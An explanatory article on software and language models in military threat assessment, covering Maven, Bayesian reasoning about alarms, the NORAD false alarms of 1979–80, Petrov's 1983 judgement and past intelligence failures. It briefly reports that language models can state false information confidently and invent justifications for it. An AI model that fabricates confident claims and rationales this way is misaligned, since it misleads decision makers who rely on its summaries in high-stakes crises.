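# Automated threat assessment and human judgement in military crises

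## What is an automated threat assessment, and where does it enter a crisis decision?

Automated threat assessment is the use of software to help judge whether an adversary can attack, intends to and is about to. Air-defence crews have used such software since at least the 1980s. In the past few years, headquarters have also begun using programs to sort satellite images and intercepted messages, and language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and write text on request) to summarise reports for senior officers.

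In 2026, during the American war with Iran that the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, the commander of US Transportation Command could get a summary of the previous 24 hours in about 15 seconds. The Vanguard USA's *Transcom built about 33 AI apps in Iran war, official says* relays an official's account that the same job used to take four or five people hours. That summary covered aircraft and cargo. In a crisis, a commander or prime minister might read in a similar summary that a hostile army's missile units have left their bases and that an attack within two days is likely. That reader has perhaps an hour, remembers an earlier crisis, already has a view of the adversary, and may be frightened or angry. The question is what people in that position do with a machine's estimate, and whether they judge better or worse for having it.

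A crisis, in this sense, is a confrontation with a high risk of war, little time and incomplete information.

### Capability, intent and imminence

A threat assessment is a judgement of whether an adversary can do harm, intends to, and is about to. Analysts can often measure capability by counting missiles, ships and runways, which show up on satellite images and take months or years to build. Signs of imminence include fuel trucks beside launchers and aircraft leaving their usual airfields. Intent is what the adversary's leaders have decided to do, or would do if pushed.

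A neighbour with a large army may have the capability to attack but not the intent, in which case it poses no immediate danger. In satellite images, a large exercise near a border can look much like the start of an invasion, because both involve real tanks and fuel trucks. They differ only in purpose, which the images can't show.

Leaders hide their intentions, sometimes from their own generals, and an adversary who expects satellites overhead can stage what the satellites record. Intentions also change, and a government in a crisis may still be undecided. Its choice may depend on what the other side does next, so there may be no settled intention for an analyst to find. The political scientist Robert Jervis observed in *Deterrence and Perception* that judging what counts as harm is generally easier than estimating whether someone will carry out a threat. Software faces the same difficulty.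 It can calculate where a missile in flight will land, because the missile obeys known physics, but no comparable law governs the order to launch. CSET, a research centre on security and technology at Georgetown University, also distinguishes predicting physical events from predicting human behaviour, and treats "What will the enemy do?" as a question whose uncertainty no system can fully remove. It adds that data about war are scarce, and that observers see human behaviour only indirectly.

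### What the software takes in and puts out

A decision-support system is software that sorts information, makes estimates or recommendations, and leaves the decision to a person. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) lists six functions of an AI-based system: taking in data of every sort, generating findings suited to each user's role, letting users build their own displays, automating steps that follow a decision, sharing one body of knowledge among many people, and connecting directly to other military systems. One of its examples comes close to a threat assessment. For a commander responsible for a whole region, the software would pick out unusual behaviour by an adversary, assess the risk and suggest ways to deter the adversary. *AI in Military Decision Support Systems* (Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang, 2024) uses the term "decision support" because it is widely used, but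 warns that such systems can also diminish the role of the person they are meant to help.

Three kinds of software matter most for judging threats. The first, sensor systems, takes in radar returns, infrared signals or video and labels the object at a given position, such as an aircraft, ballistic missile or truck. Patriot and Aegis, air-defence systems that the US military fielded in the 1980s, can also fire on incoming missiles and aircraft automatically if their operators switch that mode on. Older systems follow fixed rules, so the same input always gives the same output. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a formula that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. Newer systems learn from examples, and even their engineers often find it hard to trace how an input led to an output. In both cases, the label helps people judge capability and imminence, but a radar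 track that shows something flying towards a ship shows very little about why.

Indicator models score whole situations. They combine many measures, such as troop movements, radio traffic and fuel deliveries, into a number, perhaps a probability of attack, or a ranking of places by risk. Developers fit these models to past cases, but there are few past wars to use. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, list reported trials of this kind of prediction by the consultancy Rhombus Power and by Silicon Valley contractors who worked with US special forces on forecasting Taliban attacks. An insurgency suits such a tool because insurgents attack often, in the same country and with similar methods, so a model has many examples to learn from. There are almost no examples of two nuclear-armed states on the edge of war, so success in forecasting insurgent attacks is weak evidence that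 a model would work in a nuclear crisis.

Language models, the newest software used in threat assessment, take in reports, cables, transcripts and the output of other software, and produce summaries, answers and drafts. One of Transportation Command's wartime tools went through incoming State Department cables and summarised those likely to affect its mission, such as whether a country would let American aircraft cross its airspace. A US Army team built another that cut a reporting process from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. Their use also extends beyond clerical work to judging intent, the part of threat assessment with the least solid evidence. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for the Pentagon's Maven programme, told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models can help analysts interpret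 an adversary's intent and develop courses of action, as CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* recounts.

Text that a model composes from many sources is also hard to check. Garrett Lee, a vice president at the technology company Broadcom, described a hypothetical system that combines maintenance schedules, supply records and deployment plans to judge which units are heading for trouble. Lee raised this as a secrecy problem, but a decision maker who wanted to check the judgement would also find no single document that contains it. CSET cautions that language models can state false information confidently and invent justifications for it.

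### From sensor to decision maker

*The Intelligence Threat*, an older American military text, describes intelligence work as a cycle that starts with a question from a commander or other decision maker and ends with an answer. The question might be whether a neighbouring state is preparing to fire missiles, and the evidence might include one satellite photograph of a missile base there.

A vision model finds six long vehicles outside their shelters and labels them launchers. An analyst sees the labels as boxes on the image. She can zoom in, compare the image with last week's and reject a label. She has the best view of the raw evidence of anyone in the chain, but whether she examines it depends on how many boxes are waiting. In the Maven system, analysts remain responsible for validating the labels, and CSIS counts it as a merit that the software makes this quick. The speed is useful, but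 the record is the same whether an analyst checked a label carefully or clicked through it quickly.

The labels then go into a report. A language model may draft it, linking the launchers to an intercepted conversation between two officers and an embassy cable about cancelled leave. The analyst who signs the draft can still check which source supports each sentence and ask whether an exercise would explain all of it. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe a comparable case in which AI agents combine intercepts, imagery and social media posts, and analysts receive a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and sources beside each entry. Sources are most useful at this stage because few people further up will have time to check them.

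Next, staff officers shorten the report for a briefing. They may drop the "probably" from "six vehicles, probably launchers". A staff officer can also put the word back, or set the report beside one that points to a different conclusion. An adviser then turns the briefing into options, and by now the people in the meeting are discussing what to do on the assumption that the vehicles are launchers. The head of government can still ask what else would produce these signs, or who has looked at the photograph, but depends on other people for the answers. At each step from analyst to leader, people have less chance to examine the evidence and more power to act on it.

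Leaders have always relied on subordinates to select and condense information for them. Software changes this partly through speed and volume, and partly by bringing many of these steps onto one platform. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven gives a shared "single-pane-of-glass" view to everyone from the forward operator to the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the President (Stanley (2026), *Written Statement for the Record*). This could help, because a senior officer with access to the same screen need not rely on a third-hand paraphrase. It could also remove chances for someone working from different material to object. Croxton (2026), in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, cites the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" earlier systems for analysing data. According to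 Military Times' *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (2026), all Marine units have had to report their operations through a tool inside Maven since 7 July 2026, so reports written in the field now pass through the same software as satellite pictures.

### Maven Smart System in 2026

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video, which analysts had been watching for sixteen hours a day. Google worked on it but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over. The project grew into Maven Smart System, a platform that shows intelligence reports, imagery, radar data and the positions of friendly forces on one map. The version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and CSIS reports that the number has since risen significantly.

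Maven spread quickly, although Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco note that the first experiment by the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, in August 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022 the corps was doing with 20 people the targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003, though this compares exercises with a real war. By early 2026 every US combatant command had licences. On 9 March Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a permanent, separately funded programme and called for AI-enabled decision-making to be the "cornerstone" of strategy, according to a letter obtained by Reuters and reported in Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026). On 22 September the Pentagon official James Mazol put the number of users at over 100,000, up from about 50,000 in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). In October the Marine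 Corps opened the system to all its commands, including reserves. Officials said that Maven processes about 6 million pages of text a day (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

Allies are buying the system too. NATO acquired it in March 2025. Poland has signed a five-year agreement worth about $300 million to bring it to every branch of its armed forces under the name Saturn, according to TechRadar's *Palantir signs another major government defense deal*.

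The language model inside Maven can be replaced. Maven used Anthropic's Claude until the company refused to drop its limits on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reported that OpenAI had replaced Anthropic by late September. A staff that has learned where one model tends to go wrong may have to start again with another.

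Nearly all the published figures concern targets. Stanley credits Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran. Choosing targets in a war already under way is a different task from judging whether a war is about to begin, and there is much less public evidence about the second. In January 2026, Erskine and Miller found that AI already contributed indirectly to decisions about going to war, through the collection and analysis of intelligence. They predicted more direct contributions, which they called "imminent and inevitable". A threat assessment that Maven helped to produce may well have reached a president during a crisis since then, but no official has publicly described one.

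### The human in the loop

Officials usually answer worries about such systems by citing the "human in the loop", the person who must act before the software's output has any effect. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, wrote in March 2026 that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Palantir likewise says that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets.

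The phrase means that somebody authorises the use of force, but it doesn't specify how long that person has to decide or whether he or she has seen anything besides the system's output. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that these systems structure the choice before the human enters it, because the commander picks from a list the software made. They also identify a gap in Pentagon Directive 3000.09, the main American policy on autonomy in weapons, which covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that analyses intelligence or ranks options.

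The phrase offers even less assurance in threat assessment. A rule can require a named officer to approve firing a weapon, but nobody approves the belief that an attack is coming. A prime minister may form that belief over three briefings without anyone recording when.

A person can add knowledge that an automated assessment lacks. For example, an officer who remembers that a neighbouring country holds exercises every August can discount an alarm that fits every pattern in the data. But relying on such memories can also cause errors. People often use heuristics, rules of thumb that give a quick answer without weighing all the evidence. One common heuristic is to judge how likely something is by how easily an example comes to mind. This often works because common things are easy to recall, and nobody has time to weigh all the evidence in a crisis.

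A cognitive bias is an error that such habits of thought produce repeatedly and in the same direction. When ten advisers compare notes, unrelated mistakes tend to cancel, but if all ten overrate the danger because they remember the same surprise attack, comparing notes only makes them surer. CSET names three biases that a decision-support system may affect, particularly under stress: giving too much weight to recent events, relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias), and seeking and crediting evidence that fits what one already believes (confirmation bias). Rosen and Anderson-Samways expect confirmation bias to shape how operators treat the software itself, since people tend to accept an output that matches their expectations and scrutinise it less than a surprising one. An adviser who had expected war all along could accept an estimated 70 per cent chance of attack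 without question, while a colleague who had not could examine the same estimate closely.

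## How much does an alarm prove when real attacks are rare?

How likely an attack is after an alarm sounds depends partly on how likely it was before. Bayes' rule shows how to combine that earlier probability with the evidence from the alarm. An adviser who has expected war for months and a colleague who has not can therefore draw different conclusions from the same alarm, and both can be reasoning correctly.

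### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic is easiest in odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A probability of 1 in 100 is odds of 1 to 99. The rule is then a single multiplication:

*odds of an attack after the alarm = odds of an attack before the alarm × likelihood ratio*

The prior is the odds of a real attack before the alarm sounds. A reasonable basis for estimating it is the base rate, which is how often the threat is real in comparable situations. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the threat is real than if it is not. For an alarm, it is the detection rate (the share of real attacks that set it off) divided by the false-alarm rate (the share of attack-free occasions that set it off).

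Suppose a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000 days without an attack. Its likelihood ratio is 0.99 divided by 0.001, or 990. If the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000, the prior odds are 1 to 99,999. Multiplying these by 990 gives odds of about 1 to 101, so the chance of an attack after the alarm is about 1 per cent.

In ten million ordinary days there would be 100 attacks, and the sensor would catch 99 of them. On the other 9,999,900 days it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, so only 99 of the roughly 10,100 alarms would be real.

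If the same sensor raises an alarm in a tense crisis, when the chance of an attack on a given day is 1 in 100, the prior odds are 1 to 99. The alarm multiplies them by 990, giving odds of 10 to 1, or a probability of about 91 per cent. The sensor is no better than before, but the move from calm to crisis raised the prior odds about a thousandfold, slightly more than the alarm did. A government's judgement of how likely its adversary is to attack can therefore affect the estimate as much as an alarm from a satellite network.

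Sensors can't measure how likely an attack was before the alarm, and past alarms are only a limited guide. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation’s Missile Attack Warning System*, Senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) counted the conferences that American warning crews called to evaluate possible threats to North America. There were 78 in 1979 and 69 in the first half of 1980, and none of the 147 turned out to involve an attack. If 2 per cent of such alarms had been real, there would still have been about a one in twenty chance of 147 false alarms in a row. The record therefore suggests that the true figure was below 2 per cent, but it can't show whether it was 1 per cent or one in a million. It also covers eighteen months without a direct military confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union. Estimating the prior probability of an attack in a crisis requires a political judgement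 about which past situations resemble the present one.

Leaders can also easily count an alarm twice. A leader who concludes from an alarm that the adversary is more hostile than anyone thought, and then treats the same alarm as fresh confirmation, has multiplied the odds of an attack by 990 twice.

Software that reports a probability of attack already contains a prior. Developers who train a model on rare events often use equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks, because otherwise the model can score well by never predicting an attack. A model trained this way starts from even odds, so a report of 91 per cent implies a likelihood ratio of about 10. If the real chance of attack before the alarm is 1 in 1,000, the same evidence supports a probability of about 1 per cent. A staff officer needs to know the mix of cases in the training data to make that correction, and the reported percentage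 doesn't include it.

### What a second sensor adds

In peacetime, an alarm from a second sensor of the same quality raises the chance of an attack from 1 per cent to about 91. It multiplies the odds by another 990, so odds of about 1 to 101 become nearly 10 to 1. If the second sensor stays silent, the odds are divided by about 100, because a sensor that catches 99 per cent of attacks misses only 1 per cent of them. In the tense crisis, where one alarm puts the chance of attack at 91 per cent, a silent second sensor brings it back down to about 9.

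The multiplication is valid only if the sensors are independent, meaning that an error in one does not make an error in the other more likely. Suppose that whatever falsely triggers the first sensor also triggers the second one time in ten. The second alarm then multiplies the odds of an attack by about 10 instead of 990, and in peacetime two alarms mean about a 9 per cent chance of attack. If both displays read from one faulty computer, the second adds no evidence.

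American designers made their warning sensors independent by relying on two kinds of physics. Satellites detect the heat of a missile's engine, and ground radars later track the missile itself. Hart and Goldwater called this a "fundamental and critical design feature". AI can undo some of this independence when the data are interpreted. If the same model labels satellite images and summarises intercepted messages, one error can reach a leader as two reports that agree. A human reviewer who sees only the model's output doesn't add independent evidence either. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, warns that nuclear decision-makers may not know that AI has shaped their picture of events, because the AI sits in intelligence systems outside the formal nuclear command. Someone who doesn't know where two reports came from can't tell whether to treat them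 as independent evidence.

### Why people leave out the base rate

Base-rate neglect is the tendency to ignore or underweight the prior. The best-known demonstration is Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1973 paper *On the Psychology of Prediction*. They told participants that psychologists had interviewed a group of 100 engineers and lawyers and written a short description of each person. Some participants heard that the group contained 70 engineers and 30 lawyers, and others heard the reverse. Everyone read the same five descriptions and estimated the chance that each person was an engineer.

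By Bayes' rule, participants told that there were 70 engineers should have given odds more than five times higher than those told that there were 30. If one group answered 50 per cent, the other should have answered about 84. The typical answers were 50 and 55. Without any description, participants used the base rate and answered 30 or 70 per cent. But when they read a description that gave no hint of either profession, both groups ignored the base rate and answered 50 per cent.

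Another of their problems is more like an alarm. A cab hits someone at night in a city where 85 per cent of cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness says the cab was blue, and in tests the witness names the right colour 80 per cent of the time. The prior odds of blue are 15 to 85 and the likelihood ratio is 80 divided by 20, or 4, which gives a 41 per cent chance that the cab was blue. The most common answer was 80 per cent, the witness's accuracy. A command post would make the same mistake if it took an alarm from a 99 per cent accurate sensor to mean a 99 per cent chance of attack.

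It is uncertain how far these results apply to a real crisis. The participants were solving puzzles on paper with nothing at stake, and their answers depended on the wording. When Kahneman and Tversky made the base rate look like a cause, by saying that green cabs were involved in 85 per cent of the city's accidents, typical answers fell to about 60 per cent. Gerd Gigerenzer and Ulrich Hoffrage reported in 1995 that replacing percentages with counts, as in the ten million days above, raised the share of correct answers to problems of this kind from 16 to 46 per cent.

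Warning crews also have experience that laboratory volunteers lack. American crews held 1,544 routine missile display conferences in 1979, and anyone who sits through a few hundred learns how often there is no threat. A head of government may hear only one serious alarm in a career. Laboratory findings of base-rate neglect therefore apply better to leaders than to crews.

### Where to set the alarm

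Someone also has to decide how much evidence should set off the alarm. Signal detection theory, which engineers and psychologists developed in the 1950s from work on radar, treats this as the choice of a threshold. The detector continually measures the strength of the evidence, such as the brightness of a hot spot in a satellite's view. Missiles usually look brighter than clouds, but a very bright cloud can outshine a faint missile. Lowering the threshold therefore detects more missiles but also causes more false alarms from clouds.

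The sensor with 99 per cent detection shows how steep the trade-off between detection and false alarms can be. The table assumes that the strength of evidence follows a bell curve of the same width with and without an attack.

| Attacks detected | False alarms on attack-free days | Chance an alarm is real, if the prior is 1 in 100,000 | Chance an alarm is real, if the prior is 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
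| 99.9% | 1 in 100 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 99% | 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 91% |
| 90% | about 1 in 56,000 | 34% | 99.8% |

Reducing missed attacks from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 produces ten times as many false alarms. In a crisis, this lowers the chance that an alarm signals a real attack from 91 per cent to about 50 per cent.

The best threshold for an alarm depends on the action it triggers. A 1 per cent chance of attack is far too low to justify firing a missile, but it is enough to justify starting an aircraft's engines if losing the aircraft on the ground would be more than about a hundred times as bad as starting them unnecessarily. In principle, a warning system can have a low threshold for minor, reversible actions and a very high one for irreversible steps.

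Richard Betts, a political scientist who studies surprise attacks, argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that making a warning system more sensitive "increases the number of false alarms, which in turn reduces sensitivity". Sensitivity falls because leaders who have mobilised three times for nothing become slower to mobilise a fourth time. If they come to ignore one alarm in five, they will respond to only about 80 per cent of attacks, even with a sensor that detects 99.9 per cent. A stricter sensor that detects 90 per cent would protect them better if they always believed it.

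After three false alarms in two weeks, Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Jimmy Carter that he was determined not to let repetition cause people to ignore a real alarm (Department of Defense, *False Missile Alert*, 1980). Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, complained that "complacency" about handling false alerts disturbed him (National Security Archive, *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, 2012).

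A detector can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms if it distinguishes attacks from harmless events better, rather than just reacting to weaker signs. Two independent sensors can do this if each is set to the sensitive threshold in the table's top row and the alarm sounds only when both go off. Together they detect 99.8 per cent of attacks and raise a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. They do better on both measures than the single sensor in the middle row. This works for missiles in flight, because a missile both emits heat and reflects radar waves. It works much less well for intent, where Betts's argument is strongest, because an exercise and an invasion can look alike to every sensor.

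### The test attack of November 1979

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the US-Canadian command that watches for incoming missiles, falsely showed a mass Soviet attack. The computers automatically passed the same picture to the Pentagon and to Strategic Air Command, which controlled the US nuclear bombers. NORAD's display included more than 200 submarine-launched missiles, and the National Security Archive puts the total on the warning screens at 1,400. Earlier false warnings had looked different. *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* (Wright, 2015) describes the pattern as that of an all-out attack on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles.

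SAC and the Pentagon caught the error because they also had direct lines from the sensors. Brown told Carter, in an account that Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979) forwarded to the White House, that officers noticed contradictions within a minute. The satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had not detected the launches shown on the display, and the radars had detected no missiles from submarines. Brown wrote that the officers judged the warning false in less than six minutes, though the Air Force Historical Foundation says it took eight minutes for NORAD to be confident that no attack was under way. By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the aircraft from which a president would direct a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard.

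American planners thought an attack out of the blue was unlikely, but they still prepared for one, and relations with Moscow were worsening that year. Robert Gates, later the defence secretary, recounted that Odom woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, at three in the morning to report about 250 missiles, then called again with a figure of 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to hit back. He was a minute away from calling the president when Odom rang a third time to say that other systems showed no launches. The story is second-hand, Gates published it seventeen years later, and Brown's memo to Carter doesn't mention it. If it is even roughly right, a well-informed official took the huge number of missiles as proof of an attack.

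The congressional auditors' report *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (GAO, 1981) found that test data simulating an attack had entered the live warning computers. NORAD afterwards moved its testing to a separate site that cost $16 million. Its commander, Hartinger (1980), reported after four months of investigation that his staff could not reproduce the failure, and he left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Programmers had written the simulation to look like a real attack, so the display's likelihood ratio for attack versus test was near 1, and sensor data were needed to tell the two apart.

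### The faulty chip of June 1980

Shortly before 2:30 a.m. on 3 June 1980, SAC's display showed two missiles coming from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. SAC called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch, and within about two minutes the duty controller ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The display cleared and then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Twelve minutes after the first alarm, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and later it showed 220 that had supposedly already landed.

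Hart and Goldwater list what convinced the crews that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no sequence that a real attack would produce, and different command posts were looking at different figures. NORAD's talking paper *3/6 June False Indications* confirms that SAC and the Pentagon's alternate command post had also shown different numbers during a much shorter episode on 28 May. The command posts disagreed only by luck, because a failing chip in a communications device was replacing zeros with twos at random in messages that NORAD sent constantly to check its lines. If the device had sent the same number to all three command posts outside NORAD, their screens would have agreed, but that would not have been evidence of an attack, because all three got their numbers from one transmitter. NORAD could not see what it was sending until it added a display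 afterwards.

SAC's officers were almost sure the alarm was false, but they started the engines anyway. *False Missile Alerts* (Brown, 1980) explains that SAC no longer kept armed bombers in the air, so it had to raise their readiness at any sign of missiles, "however unlikely" the warning might later look. A low threshold for acting was defensible on 3 June, since starting the engines did little harm and SAC could reverse it. But the step still carried some risk. Journalists asked the Pentagon whether Soviet officers might read an American alert as preparation for an attack and raise their own, and an official could only reply that he hoped Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones.

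On 6 June the false alarm recurred while NORAD was running its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the error. SAC started its engines a second time and took 17 minutes to stand down. By then the display had shown false raids twice in nine days. If the chance of another false reading that afternoon was even one in two, the alarm's likelihood ratio had fallen from 990 to about 2, and SAC should probably have left the engines off. The crews were following a rule that required them to act on any indication, regardless of what they had learned three days before. They had not grown numb in the way that Betts feared. SAC later changed the rule so that, under most conditions, its duty officer had to compare NORAD's figures with the direct sensor data before alerting the bombers.

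Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the human part correctly evaluated" the error and that the United States had not come close to nuclear war. The arms-control researcher Pavel Podvig is less reassured in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), which reconstructs the events minute by minute. On 3 June, about three minutes after the alarm began, NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything. The Pentagon still convened two conferences, and the command aircraft of US forces in the Pacific took off. The incident lasted 33 minutes. Podvig argues that the assumption that an attack could come at any minute had shaped both the checklists and the judgement of the people who followed them, and that no checklist included the option of distrusting the machine.

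The senators are right about the outcome, and Podvig about the delay. Podvig's comparison with AI is also sound, though limited. In 1980 an officer could phone NORAD and ask whether the sensors had detected anything. If the screen had shown an AI system's overall assessment, the officer at NORAD might not have known how the system reached it.

### Stanislav Petrov and the five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. A Soviet satellite had reported the launch of an American missile. It then reported four more, and the computer identified them as Minutemen, which the United States kept in silos.

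Petrov had been trained to expect an American attack. Tension was high that month because the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner on 1 September, NATO was about to place new missiles in Europe, and Soviet intelligence was running a programme called RYaN to look for signs of a nuclear first strike. But Petrov also believed that an American attack would be enormous, because a small one would invite the destruction of the United States. He told the Danish journalist Anna Libak, in her *Nuclear War* (2004), that he thought the Americans were "a militant nation, but not a suicidal one".

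He also had some technical evidence. His screens did not show the trail of fire that he had seen in many real launches. He had noticed that the line between day and night was crossing the United States just as the satellite came into position, which might upset its calculations, and he knew the system was new. He rang his superiors and reported a false alarm.

*False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) gives a probable explanation for the false alarm. Near the autumn equinox, the satellite, the missile fields in Montana and the sun were in line, so high clouds could reflect sunlight into the satellite's heat sensors. The system reported more launches as other clouds began to reflect the light.

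Parts of Arab News's September 2026 account, which presents Petrov's story as a lesson for an age of military AI, are doubtful. It says he defied protocol, overruled the computer and prevented a nuclear strike. According to Libak, the alarm went to the next level of command automatically, so Petrov could not have hidden it, and he contributed a judgement that it was false. Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general and expert on nuclear forces, said in the Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) that Soviet leaders would have waited for radar confirmation before they retaliated. That doesn't diminish what Petrov did, since he couldn't be sure how his superiors would react, but it makes it unlikely that he alone stood between the alarm and a war.

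His reasoning about the five missiles was sound in Bayesian terms, as an example with invented numbers shows. In the crisis case, the prior is 1 in 100 and an alarm raises the odds of an attack to 10 to 1. Suppose that only one American attack in 1,000 would begin with about five missiles, while one false alarm in ten would show about that many. (The American chip had produced false readings of 2 and 6 as well as 2,020.) Seeing five missiles then divides the odds by 100, and the chance of an attack falls from 91 per cent to about 9 per cent.

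The result depends on the guess about American planning. If one attack in five would open with a handful of missiles, aimed perhaps at command bunkers to prevent a response, the same observation doubles the odds of an attack, and its probability rises to about 95 per cent. Petrov's rule would have led him to dismiss a small surprise attack, or a launch by mistake or by a rogue crew. It would fail badly against a country with only a few missiles to fire. It would also have treated the false alarm of November 1979 as real, because the apparent attack was as large as he thought a real one would be.

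Petrov told the Associated Press that the absence of radar confirmation also influenced him, but this was weak evidence. Soviet radars could detect warheads only when they rose above the horizon, about 15 minutes before impact, and by Libak's account Petrov had 8 to 10 minutes from the alarm to decide. At that point the radars would have shown nothing whether or not missiles were on the way, so the lack of confirmation had a likelihood ratio of about 1.

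Luck also contributed to Petrov's correct judgement. He was an analyst who had helped write the instructions for the bunker's technical staff, and he was on shift only because he was filling in for a friend. The clouds happened to trigger warnings of five launches rather than five hundred. He put his own confidence at "only 50/50", so he was far from sure that the alarm was false. His accounts come from interviews given two or three decades later, and the reasons he stressed varied between them.

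The Soviet Union seems to have drawn a more durable conclusion than the one in the popular story. Forden and colleagues report that the following year it apparently began keeping a backup satellite over the eastern Atlantic, so that it could always see the American missile fields from two very different angles. Sunlight can't reflect off the same cloud into both satellites at once, so comparing the two views would expose a false launch whether the computer reported five missiles or five hundred.

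## Why have analysts with good information misread threats?

A second satellite can show that a launch warning is false, but no sensor can record what a government intends. Intelligence services have got that question wrong even with months or years to work on it and much of the relevant evidence. In 1941, American officers did not expect Japan to attack Hawaii. In 1973, Israeli military intelligence did not expect Egypt and Syria to attack at all. In 2002, American analysts believed that Iraq held stocks of weapons that it no longer had.

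People made these errors without any machine assessment. Pearl Harbor and the October 1973 war were misses, and the Iraq estimate was a false alarm. A rule that made analysts quicker to warn might have helped in 1941 and 1973, but it would have made the Iraq estimate worse.

### Pearl Harbor, 1941

On 7 December 1941, Japanese carrier aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii and killed more than 2,400 Americans. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages since the previous year, though not messages in its main naval codes. The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* lists other clues. In January 1941 the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a report from the Peruvian minister that Japan planned a surprise attack on the base. Days before the attack, Navy analysts in Hawaii told Admiral Husband Kimmel, the fleet's commander,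 that they did not know where four Japanese carriers were.

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter set out the standard explanation in *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962): analysts struggle to pick out the clues that point to the real danger, which she called signals, from the mass of irrelevant or misleading ones, which she called noise. In September 1941, for example, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. That request stands out in hindsight, but Tokyo was also asking for reports on ships in Manila, Panama and the American west coast. Much of the noise was accurate, too. Japanese troop convoys were heading for South-East Asia, and the "war warning" that Washington sent its commanders on 27 November named the Philippines, Thailand and Borneo as possible targets, but not Hawaii.

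Wohlstetter argues that people can pick out a signal only if they are already listening for something like it. General Walter Short, who commanded the Army in Hawaii, responded to the November warning by guarding against sabotage, so his men parked their aircraft close together, which made them easier to watch but also easier to bomb. On the morning of the attack, radar operators reported a large group of approaching aircraft. The duty officer, who was expecting American bombers from California, told them not to worry. Both officers had real evidence and fitted it to an explanation they already had.

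Many Americans also assumed that Japan would not start a war it could not win. This is mirror imaging, the assumption that an adversary reasons as we do. Japan's leaders knew that the United States was stronger, but an American oil embargo was draining their reserves, and they thought that waiting would leave them even weaker. In *Pearl Harbor*, an essay that the CIA later declassified, Northridge blamed a stereotype of the Japanese as poor pilots and mere imitators, though foreign military observers in China had seen their competence at first hand. He also recalled a university professor who, using only newspapers, predicted on 5 December that Japan would probably attack that weekend and raid Hawaii. The prediction shows that someone could imagine the attack, but we don't know how many other professors predicted something else.

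Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, disputes Wohlstetter's account. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, a review of his 2013 book, Dahl argues that the Navy lacked the precise tactical intelligence needed to stop the Pearl Harbor attack. Six months later, at the Battle of Midway, the Navy had broken enough of a Japanese naval code to know an attack was coming, and commanders who had learned to take such reports seriously acted on it. The two explanations are compatible, because Wohlstetter's can account for why nobody put Hawaii high on the list even if nothing in the files could have forced them to. But if Dahl is right, better analysis of the 1941 files, by people or machines, might not have been enough.

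### The October 1973 war

Israel had much better information in 1973. Its best source was Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian with access to President Anwar Sadat's inner circle. Partly from such sources, Israeli military intelligence had built up a theory that Israelis later called "the Concept":

- Egypt's aim was a large campaign to retake much of the Sinai Peninsula, which Israel had captured in 1967.
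- Egypt could not win such a campaign while Israel controlled the air, so it would not start one until it had advanced strike aircraft, or missiles that could hit targets deep inside Israel.
- Syria would not go to war without Egypt.

Egypt did not yet have the means, so the theory implied that war was unlikely on either front. The reasoning was valid, and the premises had once been well founded. In 1972, however, Sadat decided on a limited war. His army would cross the Suez Canal and take a strip of land under the cover of its existing air defences, which would lead to negotiations that might return the rest of Sinai. This decision made the first premise false, so the second no longer gave any reason to think war unlikely.

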